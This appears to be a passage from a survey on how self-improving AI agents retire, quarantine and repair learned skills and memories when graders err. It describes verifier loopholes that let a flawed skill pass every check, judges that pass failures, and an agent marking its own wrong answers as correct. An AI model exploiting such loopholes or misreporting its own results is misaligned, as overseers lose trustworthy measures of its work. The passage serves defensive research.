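All of these rules need a grader that can recognise a failure. *The Blind Curator* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind Ratchet, examines what happens when the grader is wrong. The team deliberately corrupted a reliable automatic score, mainly on a report-writing task, then repeated the test on programming. Retirement still worked when the errors ran in both directions, with some failures graded as passes and some passes graded as failures. When the errors were only failures graded as passes, retirement stopped working beyond a sharp threshold, and more data didn't help.

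A simplified rule shows why. Suppose a system retires any skill that appears to fail more than half the time, and that the grader passes a fraction $\beta$ of failures but never fails a success. A skill with a true failure rate $F$ then has an apparent failure rate of

$$F_{\text{apparent}} = F\,(1-\beta)$$

If $\beta$ is 60%, a skill that always fails appears to fail only 40% of the time, so it stays. More trials make its removal less likely. After 100 trials, the skill has a nearly 2% chance of appearing to fail more than half the time. After 1,000, that chance is almost zero, because the measured failure rate settles near 40%.

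If the grader instead makes random errors in both directions, reversing 20% of all results, a skill that fails 80% of the time appears to fail 68% of the time, and the system still retires it. In *FlowEvo*, reversing 20% of the pass and fail labels lowered success on household chores only from 85.6% to 83.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, random errors can make some removal rules fail. *SkillMentor* (2026) removes a skill only if its success rate falls below 5%. If 20% of results were reversed, a skill that always fails would appear to succeed 20% of the time, so it would never be removed.

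For Ratchet's rule, which retires a skill at an apparent failure rate of 55% or more, a bad skill survives in the long run when $\beta$ is larger than $1 - 0.55/F$:

| True failure rate of the skill | False passes that keep it in use |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 45% of failures |
| 80% | More than 31% of failures |
| 60% | More than 8% of failures |

Real graders pass failures at these rates. The language-model judge in the smartphone benchmark passed about a third of failed runs, and the agent writing database queries marked 76% of its own wrong answers as correct. Zhang and colleagues found that retiring lessons worked reliably only when the grader passed almost no failures.

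One would also expect a lenient judge to make one-sided errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example in which a judge praised code as defensive when it actually destroyed information about errors. The judge gave the work 4 out of 5, and a human reviewer gave it 2.

A verifier loophole is the extreme case. The half-thread rule passes every time on the flawed harness, so $\beta$ is 100% for the failures it causes. The rule would score +1, the highest possible, so Ratchet would never retire it, and the cap would remove legitimate skills first.

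### How an average hides the fault

A retirement rule may stop working without lowering the overall score. Zhang and colleagues found that quality fell only when the false passes also stopped Ratchet from writing new skills. Ratchet learns from failures, so it has little to learn from when the judge passes most of them. When the judge still caught enough failures, quality held steady even though retirement had stopped working.

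The library can also look healthy, because the cap removes the lowest-scoring skills whenever new ones arrive, and a developer who counts removals will see many. Zhang and colleagues found the fault only by separating these removals from real retirements.

A bad skill is also harder to detect when it is rarely used. Suppose an agent normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, but a bad skill makes it fail every time on 2% of them. Its true success rate falls by only 1.6 points. If the judge passes 60% of failures, the measured rate falls by only about 0.6 points. Single-run scores on software repairs varied by more than 0.6 points even when nothing had changed.

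Before the agent goes into use, a developer can test the judge directly by inserting known faults into good outputs and counting how many the judge passes. This gives an estimate of $\beta$, which the developer can compare with the limit for the chosen retirement rule.

The planted defects, like a small set of trusted examples, reveal a loophole only if they include a case of it. Even then, the judge can catch most defects in a mixed set while passing every defect of one kind, so a separate detection rate for each kind would be more useful than an average.

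### Repairing and quarantining unsafe skills

SafeEvolve, the safeguard that Mao and colleagues built to stop malicious requests from becoming skills, checks each skill when an agent writes it, so it doesn't need a long record of failures. A critic reads the skill and its lineage, gives the skill a risk score and marks the unsafe passages. A second component can delete those passages or narrow an overly broad rule, but it can't add text. The repaired skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the original enters the library with the critic's findings attached.

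Later searches rank skills by estimated usefulness and risk. If a task ends in harm, every skill the agent retrieved for it receives a mark. The system retires a skill that collects too many marks, has too high a risk score or is not useful enough. Marking every retrieved skill is simple, but it also penalizes harmless skills that the agent often retrieves alongside harmful ones.

A variant called SafeEvolve-UP tries to protect useful work. It accepts a repair only if the agent can still do a small set of harmless tasks with the repaired skill. If the repair fails, the original skill goes into a reversible quarantine. The variant responds to bad results in stages, first lowering a skill's rank, then quarantining it, and finally retiring it.

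Mao and colleagues tested both versions on the agent OpenClaw with two learning methods, which gives 150 harmless tasks in new sessions. They compared them with two existing security tools and with a version of SafeEvolve that considered only usefulness:

| Safeguard | Tasks that ended in harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
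| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 5.3% | 60.7% |

SafeEvolve cut the number of harmful tasks from 32 to 6, but the agent completed 19 fewer tasks. SafeEvolve-UP recovered 17 of those tasks but had two more harmful ones. SecureClaw, which checks an agent's set-up against fixed rules, did slightly better than SafeEvolve-UP on both measures, with 7 harmful tasks and 90 completed ones.

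Retirement seems to account for much of the lost work. Without it, the agent retrieved unsafe skills on 17.3% of tasks instead of 8.7%. It completed 30 more tasks and caused harm on only two more. Two harmful tasks are too few to measure the benefit of retirement precisely, but the loss of useful work is large. Retirement probably causes this loss because many unsafe skills also contain a procedure that the agent needs.

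SafeEvolve's critic checks for recognisable dangers, such as a script that sends private settings to an outside address. It could easily miss the half-thread rule because the rule contains nothing like that.

### Keeping the verifier's evidence

Most memory systems use the verifier's result to decide what to store, then discard the details. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stores the evidence with each memory. A model scores every attempt on whether the task was completed, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. If the scores conflict or are borderline, the model checks the attempt twice more, once focusing on the evidence and once on risks.

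Each memory carries a combined score, a confidence level, a label and the time of the check. A memory becomes active only if its score is at least 0.70 and its confidence is at least 0.60. Doubtful ones can stay provisional, which is a form of quarantine. Lessons from failures go into a separate store, and the agent sees them as warnings rather than instructions. The system later uses the same evidence to rank memories, settle conflicts between them and archive weak ones.

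Wang and colleagues compared this with ReasoningBank and with a version that used the same verifier only once, before storage. MemGuard had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. These are averages over the four models on three of the benchmarks:

| Memory | Command-line tasks | Software repairs | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 74.0% | 43.2% |
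| ReasoningBank | 62.4% | 77.8% | 49.4% |
| Verifier used once | 62.8% | 78.7% | 53.0% |
| MemGuard | 65.2% | 80.7% | 55.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that one-time filtering isn't the main source of the improvement, which holds for command-line tasks and software repairs but not for WebArena, where the filter produced more than half of the gain over ReasoningBank. Besides storing evidence, MemGuard merged duplicates and resolved conflicts, so the stored scores can't explain all of the difference between it and the one-time filter.

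To see what happened to the verifier's mistakes, Wang and colleagues checked 800 of its decisions by hand and found 60 false accepts. They then followed the memories that came from them:

| What happened to the memory | Number |
|---|---|
| The verifier wrongly accepted it | 60 |
| It became active | 22 |
| The agent retrieved it | 18 |
| It influenced an action | 12 |
| The later task failed | 6 |

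The stricter activation conditions kept 38 of the 60 memories from becoming active. The agent retrieved more than four fifths of those that did become active, so most of the protection came before retrieval. The six failures may not all be due to the bad memory, because the researchers didn't rerun those tasks without it.

MemGuard also withstood random errors better than the one-time filter. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 30% of the verifier's labels, one model's success rate on WebArena fell from 58.4% to 52.1% with MemGuard and from 52.0% to 43.5% with the filter. But random errors are the easiest to withstand, and they don't claim the same protection against systematic ones. If the verifier doesn't detect an exploit, the system would store the lesson with a high score and high confidence, then favour it in later searches.

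The stored evidence could still help after someone discovers the loophole. A developer who repairs the kernel harness could use the recorded time of each check to find every lesson the old harness approved, then quarantine and retest them. Without these times, the developer would have to guess which lessons depended on the faulty check.

### Removing what a bad lesson produced

Finding and deleting the original lesson may not undo the damage. When Shang and colleagues deleted only the harmful skills they had identified, they recovered at most 17% of the lost performance.

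*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that follows the lineage of a source and hides every item that depends on it when the source turns out to be wrong. The system then rebuilds what it can from the remaining material. It restores an item only if the item passes a new check and everything it depends on has also been repaired.

Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. The new method left none when it had complete lineage records, which follows from its design. But most of the withdrawn material didn't come back. In records of tool use, the new method restored 22.4% of the items it considered repairable after a deletion and 45.1% after a correction, which supplies new material to rebuild from. If the new check has the same loophole as the old one, the half-thread rule will return.

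A memory's complete lineage is hard to define, and harder still to record. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) treats everything the model could see while writing a memory as a parent of that memory. The method took only about 140 lines of code to add to an existing memory system, but it also deletes harmless memories that were written while the bad one was in view. The model then rewrites those memories from the surviving sources. Showing the model less material at a time also limits the damage, because each memory then has fewer parents.

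*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tests a narrower record, in which a model lists only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. The record captured about half of all descendants but 95% to 100% of the conclusions that became outdated when a fact changed. It may work less well for bad advice than for a changed fact, which makes particular conclusions wrong. A flawed skill can influence how a model writes the next one without the model naming it as support.

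Either kind of record has to exist before the problem appears. *Always-On Agents* points out that repeatedly summarizing memories destroys the links that a later clean-up would follow. Even then, the developer can go back to an earlier copy of the memory.
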